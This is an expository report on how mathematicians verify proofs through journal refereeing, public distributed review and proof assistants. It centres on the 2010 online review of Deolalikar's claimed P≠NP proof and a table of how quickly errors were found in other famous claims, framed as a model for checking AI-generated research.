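# Distributed expert review of mathematical claims as a model for checking AI-generated research

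## How mathematicians decide that a proof is right

Distributed expert review is the public checking of a claim by many experts who choose to take part, without an editor appointing them. Mathematicians often work this way when someone announces a solution to a famous problem. Most papers instead go to a journal, which asks an expert to read them. For some theorems, mathematicians have also given part of the checking to proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every logical step follows. AI systems now produce a large amount of research, in mathematics and elsewhere, and people need a way to tell which of it is right. Mathematics is a natural model for this because mathematicians have long practice at judging a claim by its reasoning alone.

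### What a proof is, and how one fails

A mathematical proof is an argument that uses logic to derive a new statement from accepted ones (axioms, definitions and earlier theorems). If the accepted statements are true and every step is valid, the conclusion must be true. An experimental study may still support its conclusion if one of its ten measurements is weak, but a single false step in a proof can leave everything after it without support, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

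The following argument appears to prove that 2 equals 1. One step is false, and it is worth looking for it before reading on.

1. Let *a* and *b* be equal numbers, neither of them zero: *a* = *b*.
2. Multiply both sides by *a*: *a*² = *ab*.
3. Subtract *b*² from both sides: *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
4. Factor both sides: (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
5. Divide both sides by *a* − *b*: *a* + *b* = *b*.
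6. Replace *a* by *b*: 2*b* = *b*.
7. Divide both sides by *b*: 2 = 1.

Step 5 is wrong because it divides by *a* − *b*, which is zero since *a* equals *b*, and division by zero is undefined. This is a *fatal error*, meaning a false step that the argument needs and that has no known repair.

Suppose a reader objects to step 7 instead, because *b* might be zero. Step 1 rules that out, so the objection is a *false alarm*, a reported error that isn't one. If step 1 did not include the words "neither of them zero", the same objection would be correct, and step 7 would have a *gap*, a necessary step that the author has not justified and that may or may not be repairable. This gap could be repaired in half a line by choosing *b* = 1, but the proof would still fail at step 5.

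The absurd conclusion makes this error easy to spot. Research papers rarely contain such a hint, since experts usually find their conclusions plausible. A theorem can also be true even if its proof contains a fatal error. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), a mathematician describes finding a fatal mistake in a paper that a leading journal was about to print. The result was nevertheless true, and someone else proved it two years later.

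Real proofs are hard to check partly because they are long. According to *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009), the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up more than 10,000 pages in some 500 journal articles by about a hundred people. Frederick Almgren's main work in geometry runs to 1,728 pages. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who wondered how to become confident enough in Almgren's work to cite it and would have felt fortunate to work through it in a year.

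The other reason is that mathematicians leave steps out on purpose. They write for colleagues who can fill in routine details, and a proof that included every detail would be too long to follow. But what one expert finds obvious may take another a week to work out, and a step introduced with "it is easy to see" can contain an error.

### What journal referees check

A referee is an expert whom a journal asks to judge a submitted paper, usually anonymously. Greiffenhagen, a sociologist, interviewed 95 people about refereeing in mathematics, nearly all of them journal editors, and collected about 100 referee reports. Editors usually ask for only one report on correctness. Reading a proof takes so much work that they consider a second reading wasted effort, except for especially notable results or at top journals. One interviewee guessed that, for some papers, perhaps five people in the world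 could follow all the details.

Leading journals first ask senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether a result matters, and look for someone to check the proof only if that opinion is favorable. In a companion article, Greiffenhagen (2023) attributes this practice to rising submissions and the difficulty of checking proofs.

The interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours on one and one recalled doing nothing else for six weeks. Authors wait much longer because referees fit reviewing around their own work. On SciRev, a website where authors report how journals treated them, the first round of review averages 17 weeks in mathematics and computer science, compared with 13 weeks across all fields. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) gives the time from submission to acceptance at one of the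 society's journals as 265 days, down from 321.

Few referees read a paper line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, then for the places where the difficulty has to be. One expert described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because, having thought about the problem before, they knew where the hard part had to be. Referees slow down when a result looks too strong for its methods or when the writing suddenly becomes vague, and they read quickly through whatever seems plausible. One referee, who found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent, admitted to simply believing the second part because it was very plausible. Referees also place more trust in authors with a good record in the area. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it gives the least protection against an error in a plausible-looking passage by a respected author.

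Editors disagree about how much checking to expect. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 of them in 2009 and received 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered this question, six wanted referees to check all proofs in detail and five wanted them to check some. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The figure was 61% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones. These are a few editors' impressions, and nobody counted the errors that referees caught or missed. The same article quotes a harsher view from the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, that for most papers in most refereed journals, referees glance at the proofs and recommend publication.

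Some evidence does favor the referees. Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees of the same paper agree, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They used conferences because mathematics journals mostly use one referee per paper. A mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, while a comparison group from neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. So referees in fields built on proof do seem to agree more, but the scores measure agreement on whether to accept a paper. Computer science conferences allow reports from referees who say they did not check the details, so referees can agree without anyone having found the errors.

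When referees find a problem, it is seldom a fatal error. Much more often they report a gap or a step they cannot follow, and at that point neither they nor the author may know how serious it is. Many such reports are false alarms. One referee wrote in a second round, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Other reports uncover serious problems. While refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz emailed Wiles many questions that Wiles could easily answer, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it when Wiles presented the argument in a lecture course. Wiles eventually repaired the proof, so the flaw was a gap in the sense used above, but for about a year nobody could be sure it was repairable.

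Some cases are never resolved. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent weeks with a colleague looking for the mistake in a paper they both believed was wrong, without finding it. They remained unconvinced by the paper but had no way to persuade its author.

Errors that referees miss tend to surface when someone tries to use the result, and the author often finds them. Errors in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. The editors knew this but still wanted refereeing to continue because it "adds a bit of certainty". They held the author responsible for correctness and expected real confidence to come later, as other mathematicians used the result.

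### The argument of 1979

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had developed that last point into a general theory decades earlier. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued against program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that a program does what its specification requires. Advocates of verification wanted programming to become more like mathematics, but the three replied that these advocates had misunderstood how mathematics works.

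"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague in the hall, circulates a draft, and submits it to a journal if it still seems plausible. Readers restate it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it to other fields. Each of these steps adds confidence that the written proof alone does little to provide. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors suffice to color any map so that no neighboring regions match, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof, though both had strong reason to look for one. The dispute moved toward resolution only when a third group obtained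 a proof that agreed with the American result.

De Millo and colleagues argued that formal verifications can never go through this process because nobody wants to read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of logic and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer could accept that result only on faith. They also objected on logical grounds that no formal proof can cover the step from people's informal wishes for a program to its formal specification.

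Readers of the journal responded that November in letters printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Many were delighted with the article, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that "a general election" cannot decide which. In a later comment on that *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport wrote that the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. The longest reply, which Asperti and colleagues attribute to a writer named Maurer, answered the article's objections to verification one by one. Maurer argued that programmers trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and could come to trust verifiers in the same way. Formal proofs also need not start from first principles each time, since they can build on theorems already checked. Maurer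 conceded the objection about the informal wish but denied that it was fatal. On this view, establishing correctness takes two steps, each useless without the other: a formal one, showing that the program meets its specification, and an informal one, showing that the specification is what the users wanted.

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the article reduced funding for program verification and kept students away from the field. Its predictions, however, held up poorly. By 2009 Asperti and colleagues could cite verified compilers and computer-checked proofs of the four-color theorem and the prime number theorem, each proof tens of thousands of lines long. They could also cite a case in which the social process had failed. Hales had used a large computer calculation to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. After three years the referees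 at *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then set out to have a computer check it. Asperti and colleagues think formal checking and the social process work best together.

The 1979 article still describes well how mathematicians come to believe theorems, and the editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed four decades later said much the same. The objection about informal wishes also still applies, but it is weaker for theorems because, as Computational Complexity observes, it is clear for most of them what one wants to prove, while specifying a large program is hard. Even when the informal claim is clear to a person, someone must still confirm that the formal statement in the code means the same thing, a task this report calls the statement check.

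### Two alternatives to refereeing

In distributed expert review, specialists read a claimed proof at the same time, post their objections publicly, and argue about which are serious. A well-known case is the 2010 review of a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A group can include people who find different parts suspicious, while a journal may rely on one reader who skips the parts that seem plausible. Participants can also tell each other when an objection is mistaken. The weakness is that experts volunteer for claims that interest them, so a correct but minor result may attract no readers.

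A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof, so mathematicians don't need to find a person willing to do it. Someone must first translate the statement and its proof into code, which is called *formalization*. Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians use most today. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* says that formal proofs relieve a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they respect, and a formal proof lets them build on a stranger's work. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who helps lead this effort, points out that Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but people still have to judge whether a result matters.

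All of these methods developed when producing a proof took at least as much work as checking one, which is no longer a safe assumption. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a scope and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that this output would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so they could not dismiss the rest as noise.

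Journals are receiving more papers too. In figures covering many fields, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose by 81% at the smallest journals and by 20% at the largest. These figures alone don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. But mathematics editors were already complaining of "too many papers, not enough referees" before this rise, and a referee who needs ten hours for a paper cannot take on many more. Which of these ways of checking can keep up with research that AI systems produce faster than referees can read it, and how reliably would each catch the errors?

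## The public review of a claimed proof that P ≠ NP in 2010

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, announced a proof that P ≠ NP. Mathematicians and computer scientists checked it on a blog and a wiki, and within a week they concluded that it failed. They did most of this in writing and in public, so we can see who found what, how long it took, and which objections mattered most.

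### P, NP and satisfiability

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Complexity theory studies how many steps computations need, and its central open question is whether P and NP are equal.

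Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* gives the example of a salesman who must visit *n* cities within a mileage limit. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the miles, but the fastest methods known in 2010 for finding a route within the limit took more than 2ⁿ steps. For 100 cities, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, whereas multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes about 10,000 steps.

Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP. This is hard to prove because a proof has to rule out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

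Deolalikar worked with the *k*-SAT problem, where SAT is short for satisfiability. It has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause specifies values for *k* variables, and at least one of those variables must have its specified value. For example, "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true" is a clause of 3-SAT. A solution is a choice of values that satisfies every clause. Computers can solve 2-SAT in polynomial time. For *k* of 3 or more, the problem is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

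### Deolalikar's strategy

Deolalikar tried to show that the solution sets of some *k*-SAT problems are too complicated for any polynomial-time algorithm to produce. He used statistical physics to describe the solutions and logic to describe the algorithms.

Physicists study what happens when the clauses are picked at random. The number of solutions falls as clauses are added, until there are none. Before that point, for large enough *k*, the solutions break up into exponentially many clusters. Moving between clusters requires changing a number of variables proportional to *n*. Within a cluster, many variables are "frozen", meaning that they have the same value in every solution. Deolalikar relied on these facts for *k* of 9 or more.

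The logic came from finite model theory, which studies what a logical language can express about finite structures. In the 1980s Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved that, on structures whose elements are ordered, polynomial-time algorithms can compute exactly the properties that first-order logic can express when extended with a "least fixed point". A least fixed point is the result of repeatedly applying a rule until it adds nothing new. For example, a list might start with all pairs of neighboring numbers, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the rule might add (*a*, *c*) whenever the list contains (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*). The process stops when the list contains every pair whose first number is the smaller.

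In *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?* (Lipton, 2010), the first of eight blog posts on the claim, the complexity theorists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan outlined how Deolalikar put these together. With details from his later explanations, the argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that P = NP. Then some polynomial-time algorithm can take values for a few of the variables in a *k*-SAT problem and extend them to a full solution, if there is one.
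2. By the theorem of Immerman and Vardi, a least-fixed-point formula can express this algorithm.
3. Each stage of such a formula depends only on small neighborhoods of the structure. The solutions it builds therefore have a fairly short description, with a number of independent parameters no larger than 2 to a power of log *n*.
4. The solutions of random *k*-SAT in the clustered range need exponentially many parameters.
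5. This is a contradiction, so P ≠ NP.

### The first week

On August 6, Deolalikar emailed the manuscript to 22 researchers. Stephen Cook, who had first formulated the P versus NP question, wrote in an email that it appeared to be "a relatively serious claim". Lipton and Regan (2013) write in *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* that someone then leaked the paper to the blogger Greg Baker, who made it public on August 7 against Deolalikar's wishes.

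Lipton posted about Deolalikar's manuscript on the evening of Sunday, August 8, and called it "a serious effort". Regan had suspected a flaw in the logic after about forty minutes of reading, and said so in a comment below the post. On Monday Deolalikar released a new draft of 102 pages, up from 63. By that evening Lipton and Regan had enough comments to publish *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (2010), which grouped the comments into four main objections and named the people who raised each.

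On Tuesday Regan woke to find 205 comments under the first post and 127 under the second. Terence Tao and others had emailed overnight, proposing to organize the discussion on a wiki. Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields Medalists, had experience of this from the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians worked on open problems together online. The wiki collected the objections while the argument continued on Lipton's blog.

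On Wednesday, August 11, Deolalikar issued a third draft with a new chapter. The same day, Tao divided the question of whether the proof was correct into three: whether it worked after minor changes, whether it worked after major changes, and whether its general strategy could prove anything of interest. Lipton (2010) quoted these questions in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*. Tao answered no to the first, probably not to the second, and perhaps to the third. By Friday, he had changed the second answer to no and the third to probably not.

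Participants posted more than 1,000 comments in about a week. The blog required no credentials from commenters. One of the most perceptive used the name "vloodin", and Regan still did not know who this was three years later. Another, Arthur Milchior, was a student.

### An argument that would prove too much

The false proof that 2 equals 1, given earlier, is easy to reject because its conclusion is absurd. When a theorem is plausible, a reviewer can sometimes check the proof by applying its method to a similar statement known to be false. If the method proves that statement too, it must contain an error.

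Lipton wrote that he had used this principle many times to discard his own attempts. A reader responded with a story about a young professor at Berkeley who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. He telephoned his former adviser, the number theorist Serge Lang, who asked which properties of the zeta function the proof used. When he listed them, Lang said the proof had to be wrong, because another function had all the same properties and did not satisfy the hypothesis.

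An obvious way to check a proof that *k*-SAT is hard is to compare *k*-SAT with similar problems that are easy. Avi Wigderson and Ryan Williams, among others, asked why the argument would not also apply to 2-SAT. A harder case for Deolalikar was *k*-XORSAT, where each clause specifies whether the number of true variables among its *k* variables must be odd or even. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the clauses become linear equations, which a computer can solve by eliminating one variable at a time. For example, if *x* + *y* + *z* is odd and *x* + *y* is even, then *z* must be 1. Elimination takes polynomial time, so *k*-XORSAT is in P.

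Cris Moore, an expert on random satisfiability problems, brought up *k*-XORSAT less than four hours after Lipton's first post, though he professed "next to no comprehension of the paper". Like random *k*-SAT, random *k*-XORSAT has exponentially many distant clusters and frozen variables, and mathematicians had proved more about its clusters than about those of *k*-SAT. If such clusters made a problem hard, *k*-XORSAT would be hard.

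Deolalikar replied that the solutions of *k*-XORSAT have a short description because the equations are linear, while those of 9-SAT do not. Several commenters pointed out that this was circular. We know the short description for *k*-XORSAT because we know linear algebra. If *k*-SAT were also in P, it might have a short description that nobody had found, and the proof had to rule this out. In the comments on Lipton's *Update on Deolalikar’s Proof that P≠NP* (2010), Tao asked for the first specific step that works for *k*-SAT but not for *k*-XORSAT. He later compared the manuscript to the blueprint of a car that would apparently run just as well on tap water, whose inventor answers that "everyone knows that cars can’t run on water".

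Williams found a version of the test that stays within *k*-SAT. It starts with a *k*-SAT problem and one of its solutions, and swaps true and false throughout the clauses for every variable that is true in that solution. The chosen solution now makes every variable false. The swap only relabels the solutions, so the distances between them and the clusters they form stay the same. But the new problem is trivial, because a computer can solve it by trying "all false" first. This is not a way to solve *k*-SAT, since making the swap requires knowing a solution, but it shows that the shape of the set of solutions cannot by itself make a problem hard. By September, in the comments on Lipton's *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar's "Proof"* (2010), Gowers thought that studying the solutions of individual *k*-SAT problems had "absolutely no hope of succeeding".

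These objections came quickly because they did not require a close reading. Moore and Williams needed to know only what Deolalikar claimed and roughly which facts he used, and could compare these with problems they already understood. Someone reading line by line had to get through 102 pages of logic, probability and physics with important terms left undefined.

The test can also give a false alarm if the proof really uses a property that the easy problem lacks. One commenter passed on notes from Dimitris Achlioptas suggesting such a property. Linear equations relate the clusters of *k*-XORSAT, but probably not those of *k*-SAT. Williams had earlier objected that hard problems can have very simple sets of solutions, because satisfiability problems can be converted into equally hard ones with a single solution. A commenter called "harrison" replied that Deolalikar needed only that complicated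 sets imply hardness, not that simple sets imply easiness, and Williams agreed that the objection was not rigorous.

The test does not settle the matter alone, but it gives the author a precise question to answer. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, Aaronson called it the simplest sanity check for any attempted proof of P ≠ NP, and argued that someone who had a proof could immediately explain why the argument does not also work for XORSAT. By August 15, Lipton and Regan still saw no convincing answer.

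### The flaws in the logic

Other readers focused on steps 2 and 3, where Deolalikar turned an algorithm into a formula that depends only on small neighborhoods. In finite model theory, two elements are neighbors if some relation in the structure connects them. The theorem of Immerman and Vardi requires an order, which connects every element to every other, so there are no small neighborhoods. Deolalikar tried to avoid this problem by including only the successor relation, which connects each element to the next.

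Immerman identified two false claims in a letter to Deolalikar and explained why the argument fails. Lipton (2010) published the letter on August 12 in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*

The first was that every stage of the computation ignores the order, because the final answer does not depend on it. But a least fixed point can rebuild the whole order from the successor relation, as in the example with pairs of numbers. Each stage doubles the distance covered, so about log *n* stages are enough. So the intermediate stages can depend on the order even when the answer does not.

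The second problem was that Deolalikar considered only fixed points that collect single elements, not pairs or longer tuples. He reasoned that each tuple can be treated as a single element of a larger structure. That works only if the larger structure has relations connecting each tuple to its parts, and such relations again put everything within a few steps of everything else. Deolalikar left these relations out, and without them his formulas cannot express every polynomial-time algorithm. At best, he would have shown that NP differs from some class already known to be smaller than P, which would not have been a new result.

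Others had noticed these problems before Immerman. Paul Christiano and David Barrington had questioned the treatment of tuples by August 9. Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, credited Albert Atserias, Anuj Dawar and Steven Lindell with raising very similar objections before the letter. Regan had searched the wiki and thought Immerman's point about order was new, until Dawar pointed to a blog comment from two days earlier that made the same point. Even the people running the discussion could not keep track of it all. The repetition was still useful, since a flaw found by several specialists is less likely to be a false alarm.

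Lipton and Regan thought this flaw might be fatal. Deolalikar responded by dropping the argument about neighborhoods, and vloodin argued that finite model theory was not needed to reach a similar conclusion about polynomial-time algorithms. The flaw may therefore have been repairable, but a worse one remained in the part about parameters.

### What happens when variables are removed

Since August 11, vloodin and others had been asking what Deolalikar meant by the number of parameters. He never gave a precise definition. On August 14, Tao found that the two halves of the argument needed different definitions.

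An algorithm uses more variables than the problem contains because it has to store intermediate results. Each of these depends on only a few earlier ones, so a complete record of the computation has a simple description. But step 4 is about the solutions alone, and getting them from the record requires removing the extra variables, which mathematicians call projection. Deolalikar assumed, apparently without noticing, that a simple description stays simple under projection.

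A row of *n* switches shows why it may not. Suppose the number of switches turned on must be even. If we record after each switch whether the count so far is odd or even, each record depends only on the previous record and one switch, so every rule involves at most three values. Without the records, the only remaining rule involves all *n* switches, and no collection of rules about smaller groups can replace it.

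The "polylog parameterizability" in Deolalikar's manuscript could mean either of two properties, which participants in the discussion below *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) called "pp" and "ppp". Solutions have pp if they can be described using only the original variables, and ppp if the description may also use extra variables that are then projected out. Solutions produced by a polynomial-time algorithm have ppp. Results from statistical physics might show that the solutions of random *k*-SAT lack pp, but that would not contradict their having ppp. To complete the argument, Deolalikar would have to show that the solutions lack ppp, and vloodin expected this to run into the known obstacles to proving P ≠ NP. Tao concluded that Deolalikar had shown only that pp and ppp are different, "for which we have a simple half-page proof".

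It was an easy mistake to make. Regan explained it with the shadow of a solid object, which can have more sides than the object has faces. Lipton recalled that the analyst Henri Lebesgue once made a similar error about projections of sets. Nobody found a repair, so the error was fatal. Tao thought Deolalikar would probably have discovered it himself before sharing the manuscript if he had written down a precise definition.

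Within hours, Moore had given people a strong reason to doubt the proof, but finding this error took six days. Tao also thought working in the open had helped. Once the problems with the logic led Deolalikar to promise to remove part of it, people looked again at what the rest of the argument was supposed to show.

### Aaronson's bet

Before any of this, on August 9, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at MIT, publicly promised in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t* to add $200,000 to the Clay prize if Deolalikar won it for this proof. Deolalikar would owe nothing if he was wrong, so only Aaronson was risking money. Aaronson had a hunch that the proof would fail, and wanted to express it without doing the hard work of justifying it.

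Reactions to Aaronson's offer differed widely. An economist, James Miller, planned to use it in teaching and wished that more scientists would bet on their beliefs. A complexity theorist was grateful for something to send to everyone asking about the proof. Others called the offer nasty or elitist, and one colleague worried that it would draw attention away from the technical evaluation and toward snap judgments. Aaronson first clarified that the offer applied to this manuscript and would expire in 2019, then decided on August 12 that it had been counterproductive, because people interpreted it based on what they already thought of Aaronson's motives. The public could see from the offer how confident one expert was, which was useful while newspapers were reporting a possible solution, but it didn't help the people checking the proof.

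Aaronson had published a list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. According to the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *My last post on the alleged P NE NP paper* (2010), Deolalikar's manuscript avoided most of them. It also had few of the usual marks of a crank, since it was typeset in LaTeX, used familiar notation, and came from a respectable researcher. Aaronson had called it well written.

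After the consensus turned against the proof, Aaronson published a second list, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. One sign is reliance on descriptive complexity, the kind of logic Deolalikar used, because small differences in how one encodes a problem can greatly change its difficulty. Gasarch thought this sign "cuts both ways", because descriptive complexity is also one of the few techniques that nobody has ruled out for settling the question. Deolalikar's proof probably inspired the second list, so the list's fit with that proof is not a test of how well it works.

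### Was it worth the time?

Lance Fortnow, who wrote the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, was one of the 22 people who received the original email. In the blog post *But This One Is Different* (2010), Fortnow recalled taking a quick look and stopping at a sentence about what certain computations "must" do. Many failed proofs assume that an algorithm has to work in terms of the problem's meaning, but it can do anything that gives the right answer. Fortnow filed the manuscript with many others in a folder named "Why Me?" and later regretted not being more negative in public.

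Russell Impagliazzo, another leading complexity theorist, was "somewhat distressed" by how much time people were spending on the proof. Impagliazzo saw no original ideas in it and no list of lemmas that together implied the result. Two or three other claimed proofs had appeared that month, and the main difference seemed to be social, in that people had labelled this one "serious". Famous people then spent time on it, which persuaded others it deserved their time too. An anonymous "Concerned Citizen" agreed, and asked whether the community wanted to react like this every week.

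Tao replied that the discussion had probably saved time. Without it, dozens of experts would have heard that others were looking at the paper and each read it privately, repeating the same groundwork. The blog only made the time experts spent more visible. Tao also expected experts to recognize the next bad attempt sooner.

Nobody recorded how many hours the review took. The closest available figure comes from Science News, which reported that a dozen or so top researchers dropped their other projects for a week. At 40 hours each, that is about 480 hours, or roughly fifty ordinary referee reports at the eight to ten hours that mathematicians estimate for one. This could be too high, since Gowers, for one, was not working on it every waking hour, or too low, since it leaves out everyone else who read and commented. It is also unknown what would have happened without the blog, so Tao's claim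 of a net saving is plausible but untested.

Aaronson thought the proof would fail, but was less dismissive than the bet might suggest. He thanked Deolalikar for bringing the field together and was "unbelievably grateful" to the researchers who had dropped everything to check the proof. Their work was one reason he felt free to go on with his vacation. Alexander Razborov, whose results limit how anyone can prove P ≠ NP, was fending off Russian journalists and found it handy to refer them to the blog.

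Many participants enjoyed the review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped organize it, called it "the Nerd Superbowl" and said that logicians, physicists and computer scientists do not interact like this even at conferences. A year later, in *Deolalikar’s Claim*, Lipton (2011) was still amazed at "the power of the crowd". But by 2013 Lipton and Regan knew of no positive result from Deolalikar's work. Regan observed that tearing down potential proofs is easier than building them up.

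The review was very effective at finding errors. Three years later, Lipton and Regan still believed it had found all the major ones in under two weeks, though nobody has checked this independently. The people who found them were mostly a few specialists, each of whom knew one part of the subject unusually well. They took part because the problem was famous and the claim was already attracting attention.

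Fortnow also reached the right conclusion, in only minutes. But one correct rejection does not show how often such a quick filter would reject a valid proof. Valid proofs can be rejected. One commenter mentioned Kurt Heegner, whose solution to a well-known problem in number theory was accepted only after his death. An outsider would also have found Fortnow's reason hard to evaluate, whereas anyone with the right training could follow the objections on the blog.

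### What Deolalikar did

Concerned Citizen advised authors to send a proof quietly to a few experts before circulating it more widely. Deolalikar had more or less done that, but one of the recipients leaked the proof. If the recipients had kept it private, he could have dealt with the first objections before anyone else saw them.

The review was much slower because Deolalikar's manuscript did not state precise lemmas. Readers had to guess what a passage meant, refute that, and then consider whether he had meant something else. Impagliazzo complained that people were treating the proof as invalid only if no possible interpretation worked. Gowers asked for a proper synopsis that would reduce the problem to a series of simpler ones.

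Deolalikar stayed out of the public discussion. He answered by email and through new drafts, and his replies tended to miss the main point. His statement of August 11 dealt with 2-SAT, which Lipton and Regan considered a relatively easy question. A three-page synopsis that weekend did not address Immerman's central objection, that the formulas in the proof fail to capture all of P. He promised to address everything in a version for journal review, and within days he removed the drafts from his website. Fortnow and Gasarch called on him to retract the claim.

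Deolalikar did not withdraw his claim, and the reviewers had no authority to reject it. An editor can decline a paper, but participants in a distributed review can only publish their reasons and stop reading. In 2011 Deolalikar told Lipton that referees were checking an expanded version, which he would not show to the public. Lipton worried that leaving such a claim unresolved could lead to disputes over credit if someone else later proved the result. By 2013 the manuscript had reportedly grown to about 200 pages, and Deolalikar still said on his web page that he had fixed all the issues and would post the final version once he heard back from the journal.

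## How quickly and how reliably experts have caught errors in other claims

Readers took six days to find the fatal error in Deolalikar's manuscript. They have caught errors in some other famous claims sooner, but have taken years or decades to catch others. The table shows the time from each claim's announcement until someone identified a serious problem. Most of these times are approximate because people often voice a doubt privately before anyone states it in full.

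| Date | Author and claim | Who found the problem | Days to detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Dulac: a theorem on differential equations in the plane | Yulij Ilyashenko | about 21,000 (58 years) | Ilyashenko and Jean Écalle published new proofs around 1991 |
| 1991 | Kapranov and Voevodsky: an algebraic description of shapes | Carlos Simpson | about 2,500 (7 years) | The theorem is false; Voevodsky accepted this in 2013 |
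| June 1993 | Wiles: Fermat's Last Theorem | Nick Katz, as a referee | about 60 | Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof in September 1994 |
| July 2008 | Li: the Riemann hypothesis | Terence Tao and Alain Connes | about 2 | Li withdrew the paper within a week |
| September 2011 | Nelson: arithmetic is inconsistent | Tao and Daniel Tausk | 1 or 2 | Nelson withdrew the claim within a week |
| August 2012 | Mochizuki: the abc conjecture | Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix | about 2,200 (6 years) | Disputed |
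| January 2014 | Otelbaev: the Navier–Stokes equations | Readers on online forums | under 40 | Otelbaev conceded in February |
| November 2015 | Babai: a fast test for graph isomorphism | Harald Helfgott | about 420 | Babai repaired the proof within a week |
| August 2017 | Blum: P ≠ NP | Readers of blogs and forums | about 5 | Blum withdrew the claim that month |
| November 2026 | Masullo: the generalized Riemann hypothesis | Readers using AI models | under 1 (8 hours) | Unfinished draft |

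### Four claims that failed within weeks

The number theorist Xian-Jin Li based his 2008 claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on work by Alain Connes, who had found a formula connecting the zeros of the zeta function with any finite set of primes. Extending the formula to all primes at once would prove the hypothesis. To attempt this, Li took a function defined on one space, set it to zero on the rest of a much larger space, and applied a Fourier transform, which adds up the function's values over the larger space. Connes stopped reading at that point. With finitely many primes, the smaller space fills almost all of the larger one, but with all the primes it has zero volume, so the function contributes nothing to the sum. Tao had meanwhile objected to an earlier equation, which would have given the function a symmetry it does not have.

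Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that the usual axioms for whole numbers lead to a contradiction. His argument used a theorem of Gregory Chaitin about the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given number. By this theorem, every consistent set of axioms has a limit *L*, and the axioms cannot prove that any particular number's shortest program is longer than *L*. More complicated axioms need a larger limit. Nelson's argument used more than 2^*L* different restricted sets of axioms while keeping *L* fixed. Tao pointed out that there are not enough short descriptions for so many sets, so some of them must be too complicated for that limit. He worked this out from Nelson's outline, before a full proof was available. Nelson first defended the argument, then thanked Tao and withdrew it.

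Mukhtarbai Otelbaev, a Kazakh mathematician, claimed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. His paper was in Russian, which many of the people best able to judge it could not read, so volunteers began translating it. Otelbaev had derived the result from a general theorem about abstract equations, and readers disproved the theorem by constructing an equation that met its conditions but not its conclusion. His claim about Navier–Stokes now appears to be wrong too. According to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and collaborators released a proof in November 2026, with a version in Lean, that solutions can blow up in finite time.

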